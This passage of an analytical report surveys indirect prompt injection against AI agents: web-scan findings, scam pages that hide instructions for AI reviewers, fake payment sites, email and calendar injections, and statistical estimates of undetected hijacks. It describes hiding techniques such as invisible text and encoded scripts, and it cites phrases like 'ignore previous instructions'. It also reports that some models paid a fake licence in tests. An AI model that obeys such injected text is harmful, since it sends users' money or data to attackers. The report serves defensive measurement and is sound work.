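Khodayari and colleagues searched part of the same archive, 1.2 billion pages from October 2025, for 3,963 phrases. They found 27,860 possible injections and confirmed 12,075 of them on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. They found the rest of the study's 15,387 injections by searching Censys and Shodan, two services that scan machines connected to the internet.

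The table groups the injections by apparent purpose. Some injections had more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Make the AI produce nonsense | 8,469 | 1,840 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
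| Run a damaging command | 157 | 24 |
| Steal information | 13 | 10 |

Thirteen injections, fewer than one in a thousand, tried to steal information. Nine of them asked the AI to reveal its instructions, and four asked for other secrets. Fewer people were involved than the total suggests, because 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. The most common template, which told the AI to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times.

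Some of the text that looks most like an attack came from defenders. In 598 cases, site owners had set traps that told AI visitors to contact an outside address or do something else that would reveal them as AI. A scanner that counted every such instruction as attempted theft would badly overcount attempted thefts.

Almost all the injections (99%) contained an instruction for the AI to abandon its current task. But Khodayari and colleagues had searched for phrases that give this instruction, so the figure partly reflects their method and does not show that attackers rarely use subtler wording.

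A scan also cannot show whether any agent followed the injected text. The researchers therefore ran 5,200 tests in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Some smaller models followed the injections in up to 8% of tests when they received pages as plain text. When the pages kept their structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. Most injected text on the web would probably have failed against a summarising tool, though an agent that can send email or make payments may behave differently.

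### Unit 42's scam advertisement

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found clearer evidence of crime. Its *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, draws on telemetry, the data that the company gathers automatically from its products and scans. It describes one scam advertisement in detail and 12 other cases briefly, and counts 22 techniques for hiding or wording injected text.

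One scam page sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve the page. Some used invisible text, and others used lookalike letters from foreign alphabets or repeated the instruction in French, Chinese, Russian and Hebrew. One script stored its instructions encoded and decoded them only after the page had loaded, so a search of the page's source code for ordinary phrases would have missed them.

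The page was plainly designed to cheat real customers, and its author had worked hard to fool a machine. But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this kind of attack succeeding against an ad reviewer in real use.

The other cases range from fraud to jokes. One site impersonated a betting platform and included instructions for AI systems to recommend it as the only trusted source. Another included instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. A spa asked AI systems for only positive reviews, and a blog post contained an instruction for AI systems to print the word "cabbage" five million times.

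Unit 42 found in its telemetry that the most common aims were irrelevant output (28.6%), destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI moderators (9.5%). It gives no total, but its other percentages imply at least 250 web addresses, because 4.3% of them ended in .dev and 4.0% in .org, and a gap that small is impossible in a smaller sample.

The group rated each case by what the attacker wanted, because it had little information about which techniques succeeded. A hidden comment telling an AI to delete its database counts as "critical" even if no agent obeyed it. Google found similar commands and attributed them mostly to experiments and pranks. Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against these attacks, claims that attackers are actively weaponising the technique. Attackers are planting the text, but it is unproven that they are hijacking agents with it.

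### Fake software and a false report of losses

Later searches found more fraud aimed at agents. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten pieces of injected text that the security company Forcepoint found on live websites. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the findings came out in the same week as Google's, and Forcepoint also looked for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". The two searches therefore probably missed the same kinds of attacks.

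In July, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two campaigns. In one, a website posed as documentation for a Python library, a package of ready-made code. Hidden text told AI agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence with a card or cryptocurrency. The site also showed the payment options to human visitors. In the other, a copy of the cryptocurrency site DeBank contained hidden text telling AI systems to rank the copy first in searches for the real site.

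Zscaler tested both attacks on 26 models. Four models made the payment, among them Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two others accepted the fake DeBank site as genuine in some conditions, but no model did when it also had the real site for comparison. Zscaler calls these results "measurable real-world impact", although it ran the payment tests in a closed environment with no real money and no spending limit.

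The criminal's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested. Zscaler suggested that these payments might have come from earlier attacks. The report therefore shows that someone tried to rob agents, but not that any agent paid.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that studies economic policy, runs a monitor of AI incidents that lists this attempt as a theft. The monitor's AI-generated entry, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), states that the campaigns caused unauthorised payments and financial losses, but the original report contains no such victims. Errors in public records can therefore make attacks look more common as well as less common.

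Counts from different companies can also overlap. Unit 42 and Zscaler both list a website that tried to make agents buy running shoes, so adding their cases together would count it twice.

### Attacks by email

The web searches could not have found the white text in the supplier's email. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, is a better source on this kind of attack because the company protects customers' email and monitors criminal forums. Sellers on those forums offered tools that add hidden instructions to emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, starting at about $150 a month.

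One tool produced emails with white text on a white background, as in the accounts case. Another produced an ordinary-looking confidentiality agreement whose PDF file contained an instruction to send every spreadsheet to an outside address. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, found nothing wrong with the file. Proofpoint was not sure that an agent would read the part of the file where the instruction was stored.

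The calendar invitation could be particularly hard to investigate. It appeared in the victim's calendar without the victim accepting it, and it contained instructions for the assistant to upload data and then delete those instructions.

Despite these sales, Proofpoint had not seen criminals use hidden-text injection regularly or on a large scale. The company suggests that criminals have little incentive to change their methods while tricking people still works so well, though it acknowledges that this is speculation. Its observation is stronger evidence than the absence of such attacks from web scans, because Proofpoint inspects email. The evidence is strongest for mass mailings, since a single message written for one clerk, in the style of an ordinary business request, might never attract attention.

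Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026) stated in May that prompt injection had only a handful of documented victims. Darktrace sells email security and would benefit from a larger figure, so its low estimate is fairly credible as a description of what was publicly known.

Criminals have also aimed prompt injections at email filters. According to Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams*, Sublime Security found phishing emails with invisible text meant to make AI filters classify them as safe. If this works, the email reaches a person, who may give away a password. The victim would probably report ordinary phishing, since the injection affected a filter that the victim never sees.

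### Decoys

Security researchers often study criminals by setting up honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract attackers and record what they do. Most research on honeypots and AI agents, however, is about agents that criminals use to break into computers. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes an early use of honeypots to detect such agents.

 

According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), several of these honeypots use prompt injection themselves, either to make the attacking agent reveal what it is or to sabotage its work. Newer models increasingly resist these injections, and some attacking agents can recognise a decoy. One called Rouxii identified 97% of a set of publicly available honeypots when its instructions included clues to look for, but only 19% when they did not.

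To find people who hijack other people's agents, researchers would need a different decoy, such as an invented employee with a mailbox, an AI assistant and a folder of fake contracts. They could log everything the assistant read and did, which would show whether an attack had arrived and whether it had worked. Such a decoy would mostly attract mass mailings, because a criminal who chooses victims carefully would want a company with something worth stealing.

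### Monitoring by AI providers

An AI provider can see much more of a hijack than someone scanning web pages can, because the injected text and the agent's tool calls usually pass through the provider's systems. OpenAI uses automated monitors to identify and block prompt injection. The monitors can also catch people who use its platform to develop attacks before they try them on a victim. OpenAI also runs simulated attacks against its browser agent, but these reveal flaws in the agent rather than victims of real attacks.

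Even if a provider can see the whole session, it may not know which actions the user wanted, especially if the request was broad. A monitor that detects the white text can block the attack, and the provider can count the attempt. An attack that the monitor misses may succeed and go uncounted, so a provider's figures are likely to be least complete for the attacks that worked.

Comparing activity across customers could reveal some of these attacks, for example if assistants at 20 unrelated companies sent files to the same unfamiliar address in one week. An attack on a single company would leave no such pattern.

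### How people discovered known attempts

The table covers five real uses of injected text, all confirmed as attempts but none as hijacks. "Unknown" means that a calculation isn't possible because no start date is public.

| Attempt | Discovered by | Time to discovery | Trace that revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud's instructions to customers' agents | A developer using the service | Days at most | Failed requests that returned instructions |
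| "Military glasses" advertisement | Unit 42 | Unknown | Hidden text in the page's code |
| Fake Python library | Zscaler | Unknown | Hidden text and linked code repositories |
| Fake DeBank site | Zscaler | Unknown | Hidden text on a lookalike site |
| Phishing emails aimed at AI filters | Sublime Security | Unknown | Invisible text in the emails |

Users discovered only one of the five cases, Alibaba's, which was a company's countermeasure rather than a crime. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), a developer's agent had been sending ordinary queries through Alibaba's official command-line tool for about an hour when many requests began to fail. Some returned a long block of English text with a request for the agent to report the computer's login name and internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task and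 instructions.

The developer sent none of the data and published his findings the same week. Alibaba Cloud replied that it had been trying to distinguish suspected automated abuse from normal use, and promised to stop returning such text. It has not disclosed whether any other customer's agent sent the data.

The developer noticed because his work stopped. If the servers had returned correct answers with the same request attached, he would have had much less reason to read them. A web scan would have missed the text because, according to The Hacker News, it appeared only when a request to the servers included the official tool's exact identifier. Another forum user tried to reproduce the behaviour and could not.

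The web attackers were conspicuous in other ways. Whoever wrote the glasses advertisement had labelled the injections in the page's code, with notes like "Layer 1". The person behind the fake Python library had ten public code repositories linking to similar sites, which allowed Zscaler to connect them. Both sites that Zscaler described were full of search keywords, because an attack that relies on agents visiting a page needs the page to be easy to find. This also helps researchers find the injected text, unless the site shows it only to agents.

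These cases were therefore discovered largely because the attacker put text in public, sent it to many people or interrupted someone's work. The web scans found thousands of pranks and defensive notices but very little competent theft, which is good evidence that mass attacks through web pages were immature between October 2025 and February 2026. The scans are much weaker evidence about targeted attacks, because someone who wants one furniture maker's contracts needs to send only one email and has no reason to publish the injected text.

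## How many attacks could be hidden

Searches have found plenty of injected text but hardly any confirmed hijacks. Nobody can count the hidden hijacks, but arithmetic shows how many there could be and what evidence would narrow the range.

### Multiplying the five steps

Let N be the total number of hijacks, and let p₁ to p₅ be the chances that a hijack passes each of the five steps to a public report. Each chance applies only to hijacks that passed the earlier steps, so p₄ is the chance that a company reports an attack it has already recognised. Then

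expected public cases = N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If ten hijacks have become public, the estimate of N is ten divided by the product of the five probabilities. The table gives this estimate for two invented sets of probabilities.

| Step | Chance of passing, poor observation | Hijacks left | Chance of passing, good observation | Hijacks left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hijacks | | 2,470 | | 55 |
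| Recorded | 0.5 | 1,235 | 0.9 | 50 |
| Examined in time | 0.3 | 370 | 0.8 | 40 |
| Recognised as prompt injection | 0.3 | 111 | 0.7 | 28 |
| Reported | 0.3 | 33 | 0.6 | 17 |
| Published with the cause | 0.3 | 10 | 0.6 | 10 |

Ten public cases could come from about 2,470 hijacks under the first set of probabilities or about 55 under the second. Each probability in the second set is less than three times its counterpart in the first, but the differences multiply, so the totals differ by a factor of 45. Chance adds less uncertainty. At 95% confidence, a count of ten is compatible with an expected number from about five to 18, which would put the first total between roughly 1,200 and 4,500 and the second between about 26 and 100.

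Nobody has measured any of the five probabilities for prompt injection. Surveys of cybercrime victims give a rough idea of the fourth for other crimes, but the rest are guesses. Any total calculated from the public cases therefore depends largely on which probabilities are chosen.

### Conspicuous and quiet hijacks

The calculation also treats all hijacks alike, although a missing payment is far more likely to come to light than a copied file. Suppose there were 1,000 hijacks. Fifty were conspicuous, each with a 50% chance of becoming public, and 950 were quiet, each with a 0.1% chance. The expected number of public cases is

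50 × 0.5 + 950 × 0.001 = 25 + 0.95 ≈ 26

Conspicuous hijacks make up 5% of all hijacks but 25 of the 26 public cases. An analyst who studied those 26 cases might reasonably conclude that hijackers mostly steal money and that about half of all hijacks become public. The analyst would then estimate a total of 52 hijacks and miss nearly all the inconspicuous ones.

Trends in the public count would be misleading too. If the quiet hijacks doubled to 1,900, the public count would rise by only about one, too little to notice. If the conspicuous ones doubled to 100, the public count would nearly double, even though the total had risen by only 5%. The theft of the supply contracts would have been one of the quiet cases if the competitor had been more careful with the prices.

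### A search that finds nothing

Researchers could search agents' logs instead of relying on public cases. Suppose an AI provider checks a million randomly chosen sessions with a detector that catches half of all hijacks, and finds none. If six sessions per million were hijacked, the provider should expect to detect three, and the probability of detecting none would be e⁻³, or about 5%. The provider could therefore conclude with about 95% confidence that the rate is below six hijacks per million sessions.

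The 95% upper limit is six hijacks per million sessions, because a higher rate would have produced at least one detection more than 95% of the time. The true rate could be zero, but a rate just under the limit would mean about 6,000 hijacks in a billion customer sessions.

The limit depends heavily on the detector's catch rate. In Pai's experiments, one model's detection rate fell to 10% when the injected text matched the style of the surrounding document. At that rate, the same clean search would be consistent with up to 30 hijacks per million sessions, or 30,000 in a billion. The provider can plant test attacks to measure how many its detector catches, but the result applies only to attacks like the ones it planted.

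Somebody would also have to check every false alarm before the provider could report that it had found nothing. The sample must be random too, but customers with zero-retention agreements would be missing from it, and companies that volunteer their logs probably have better security than those that don't.

A larger search could lower the upper limit on the hijack rate. Anthropic's 2026 review of its own models' behaviour covered about 481 million transcripts. If a provider searched that many random customer sessions with a detector that catches half of all hijacks, and found none, the limit would fall to about 12 hijacks per billion sessions.

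The same reasoning applies to the public record. Even if no hijack had become public, the expected number of public cases could be as high as three, which would allow about 740 hijacks under the poor-observation probabilities.

### Counts of exploited software flaws

Security researchers have long faced a similar problem in counting zero-days, which are software flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available. Google, which has tracked publicly known cases since 2014, counted 25 in 2020 and 58 in 2021. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, Stone (2022) attributes most of the increase to better detection and disclosure. The number of people and organisations reporting zero-days had doubled from 10 to 20, and vendors found 17 in their own products, up from five the year before.

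Some of the increase came about because Google's Android team and Apple had just begun to label, in their security notices, the flaws that attackers were exploiting. Anonymous reporters had supplied 12 of the flaws labelled in 2021, and Stone thinks the public would probably not have learned that attackers were exploiting those 12 without the labels. The total would then have been 46.

The totals for past years also change. By the time Google published *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023), its zero-day count for 2021 had grown to 69. That article counted 41 for 2022, but *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) puts every year from 2021 to 2025 between 60 and 100. Google has therefore either added at least 19 cases from 2022 or changed how it counts.

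The count also depends on the definition used. Charrier and colleagues count 90 zero-days for 2025. Greig's article *Google* (2026), for the news site The Record, reports that Google counted 127 flaws disclosed and exploited that year, including some that attackers exploited after a fix was available.

When the total fell by about 40% in 2022, Google declined to treat this as a clear improvement. Flaws might have become harder to exploit, but defenders might also have become slower to notice attacks, or attackers might have done just as well with phishing. A low count of hijacks could have similar explanations.

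Some kinds of zero-day are almost absent from Google's list even though attackers have obvious reasons to want them. Stone found only two in messaging apps since 2014 and none in cloud services. In 2022, Google found no new public examples of zero-click attacks, which need no action from the victim, but said it knew several attackers were using them. These attacks often leave no visible sign, much like an agent's hijacking by email. Charrier and colleagues think their 2025 count of 14 zero-days in routers and similar equipment is too low, because most such devices can't run the usual security software. A company whose agent runs on a provider's servers has similar trouble detecting attacks.

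The zero-day record suggests that the count of known hijacks could rise or fall sharply even if criminals' behaviour didn't change. If AI vendors began to label the flaws that attackers had used against customers, the count might double in a year.

The comparison fails in other ways. A zero-day is a specific defect in specific code, so once one investigator finds it, others can look for the same defect and the vendor can fix it. Prompt injection often involves no such defect. Google also counts flaws, not successful attacks, which are what this section tries to estimate. For example, a single campaign in 2021 added four to Google's count because the attackers used four flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server together.

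The attackers differ too. The zero-day attackers that Charrier and colleagues could identify in 2025 were mostly spies and companies that sell surveillance tools, who have the skill and the motive to stay hidden. Anyone can send an email containing injected text, and careless amateurs should be easier to catch. This is a reason to expect a larger share of hijacks than of zero-days to become known, although agents' poor logs are a reason to expect a smaller one. The zero-day data can't provide a multiplier for estimating total hijacks from known ones, because Google does not know what share of zero-days it misses.

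### Estimating a total from overlapping lists

Statisticians have a method for estimating how many members of a group nobody has observed. It is called capture-recapture, and *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains it with the example of biologists counting animals. Suppose they catch 100 fish in a lake, tag them and put them back. Later they catch 80, of which 20 have tags. A quarter of the second catch has tags, so the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish, and the lake holds about 400. In general,

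N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / n₁₂

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches and n₁₂ is the number caught both times. Researchers have also used the method to estimate how many faults remain in a large program.

Capture-recapture estimates can use lists of known cases instead of catches of animals. Suppose AI providers knew of 30 hijacks, security companies hired by victims knew of 20, and six were on both lists. The estimated total would be 30 × 20 / 6 = 100 hijacks. The two lists together would contain 44, leaving an estimated 56 that neither group knew about.

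With so few cases, the estimate is fragile. If chance had put three hijacks on both lists instead of six, the estimate would double to 200. If the lists had no case in common, the formula would divide by zero. Researchers who study modern slavery often have this problem, because each list of victims covers only a small part of a hidden crime. *Multiple Systems Estimation for Sparse Capture Data* (2019) develops methods for lists that do not overlap. Researchers would still need lists of actual hijacks, and the public lists consist mainly of flaws and attempts.

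The simple formula also assumes that the population does not change between catches, that every member has the same chance of capture, that the catches are independent, and that nobody confuses one member with another. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), a paper on counting war deaths in Gaza, sets out these four assumptions.

Researchers could meet the first assumption by counting only hijacks from a fixed period. Independence is harder to ensure because public sources copy from one another. The OECD monitor's entry on fraudulent payments by agents comes from Zscaler's report, so finding the campaigns in both places doesn't help estimate how many others exist. Copying inflates the overlap, which makes the estimate too low. If the security companies had taken all 20 of their cases from the providers' list of 30, the formula would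 estimate a total of 30 cases, with none hidden.

Matching cases across lists would also be difficult. Victims often want to stay anonymous, and the incident involving the supply contracts might appear as a data leak on one list and as a prompt injection on another. An analyst who failed to match the two entries would undercount the overlap and overestimate the number of attacks.

The largest errors arise when some hijacks are much more likely to be listed than others. Take the 1,000 hijacks from the earlier example, and suppose that two independent lists each capture half of the 50 conspicuous ones and 0.1% of the 950 quiet ones. Each list would have about 26 cases, with about 12.5 on both, so the estimated total would be 26 × 26 / 12.5, or about 54. The estimate would leave out almost all the quiet hijacks even though the lists were independent, and the analyst would have no warning of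 the error.

The method might work better inside a single provider. One team could search sessions for injected text while another looked for actions the user had not requested, and the overlap between their findings would help estimate how many hijacks both had missed. But both teams could easily miss an injection that politely asked for contracts when the user's own instruction was vague.

### Consequences that should be visible

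Some hijacks should be discovered even if the victim keeps poor logs. A company that loses a large sum will look for it. An extortionist has to contact the victim, and a thief who wants to sell stolen data has to advertise it to buyers. Injected text sent to thousands of companies will reach some that inspect their email. Researchers can therefore look for these signs to test whether thousands of hijacks are hidden.

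Suppose there have been 2,500 hijacks. If 2% were large thefts, and each theft had a 30% chance of becoming public along with its cause, we would expect about 15 public cases, and the chance of having none would be less than one in a million. If only 0.1% were large thefts, we would expect 0.75 public cases, and the chance of having none would be about 47%. The 2%, 0.1% and 30% are invented, but the example shows that a large hidden total is plausible only if nearly all the hijacks are of a kind that rarely becomes public.

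According to Charrier and colleagues, attackers were using a zero-day in Oracle's E-Business Suite, a set of business programs, by 9 August 2025. In late September, somebody claiming to belong to the extortion group CL0P emailed executives at many organisations and said the group had their data. Some of the thefts may have gone unnoticed for about seven weeks, until the emails arrived. A gang that stole data through a hijacked agent would also have to contact its victim to get a ransom. But the victim would not learn from the demand how the gang got in, and without a trajectory log it might blame a stolen password.

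Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied criminal forums more systematically in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*. They collected 97,895 threads related to AI, from November 2022 to December 2025, sorted them into topics by computer and closely analysed 3,203. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions. They found that AI had caused little disruption to cybercrime. Criminals used it mainly for activities that were already highly automated, such as manipulating search results and running fake social media accounts.

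None of the 11 AI-related topics the study identified was about hijacking other people's agents. The nearest was jailbreaking, which criminals used to make chatbots answer their own questions. The search terms included "prompt", so the collection should have contained threads about prompt injection. But the researchers had not set out to measure hijacking. Their software needed at least ten similar threads to create a topic, and it could not assign 44% of the threads to any topic on a group of AI boards used as a check. The study also excluded organised crime groups and government hackers, who would be better able to run a careful attack on one company.

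A smaller study of 163 threads on 21 forums from January to July 2025 suggests the same. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* lists its main themes, including repurposing ordinary AI services, selling criminal AI products and adapting models to particular crimes.

By July 2026, however, Proofpoint had found forum sellers offering prompt injection tools. One planned method was to hide instructions in the text description of an online advertisement's image, telling agents to steal passwords from files on the user's computer. Advertisements reach many people, including researchers, so a large campaign of this kind should be fairly easy to discover. The forum evidence suggests that a market was beginning to form in 2026 and gives little support to the idea that a large one had existed for years.

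None of these studies checked whether stolen data on sale came from hijacked agents, or whether extortion gangs used such agents to break in. A researcher could ask both questions in a sample of cases, though many victims would be unable to answer.

Hughes and colleagues warn that what researchers achieve in a laboratory is a poor guide to what criminals do. They mention Rowhammer, a method of corrupting a computer's memory that is rarely used in ordinary cybercrime because it is so complex. The comparison is imperfect because prompt injection may require only a well-written email.

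Criminals can adopt a published attack quickly when it suits them. Greig describes a flaw in BeyondTrust software that one group of attackers was exploiting within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within a week. Researchers have been publishing indirect prompt injection attacks since 2023, but defenders have seen no comparable rush to use them. This is some evidence that few criminals have found them worthwhile, perhaps because cheaper methods such as phishing still work. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because defenders are much better at spotting attacks on ordinary software than prompt injections.

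Someone who believes many hijacks are hidden can explain away each of these findings. If few cases are public, the attackers are good at hiding. If a search of logs finds nothing, the detector failed, and if the forums are quiet, the criminals are talking somewhere else. Each explanation could be true, but evidence favours one theory over another only if it is more likely under that theory. If forums are equally likely to be quiet whether hijacks are rare or secret, quiet forums are no reason to believe either. A theory that fits every possible result is not supported by any of them. The theory that good defences stop nearly all attacks has the same weakness if its supporters count every missing case as a success.

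The hidden-attack theory would be more useful if it specified which kind of hijack is common and how common it is. For example, one version might be that attackers quietly copy files through one in every 100,000 agent sessions and use the files themselves, without selling them or demanding money. This would explain why forums and extortion cases reveal so little, but researchers could still test it. If it were true, a provider that searched a million random sessions with a detector that catches half of such hijacks should find about five, and the chance of finding none would be below 1%.
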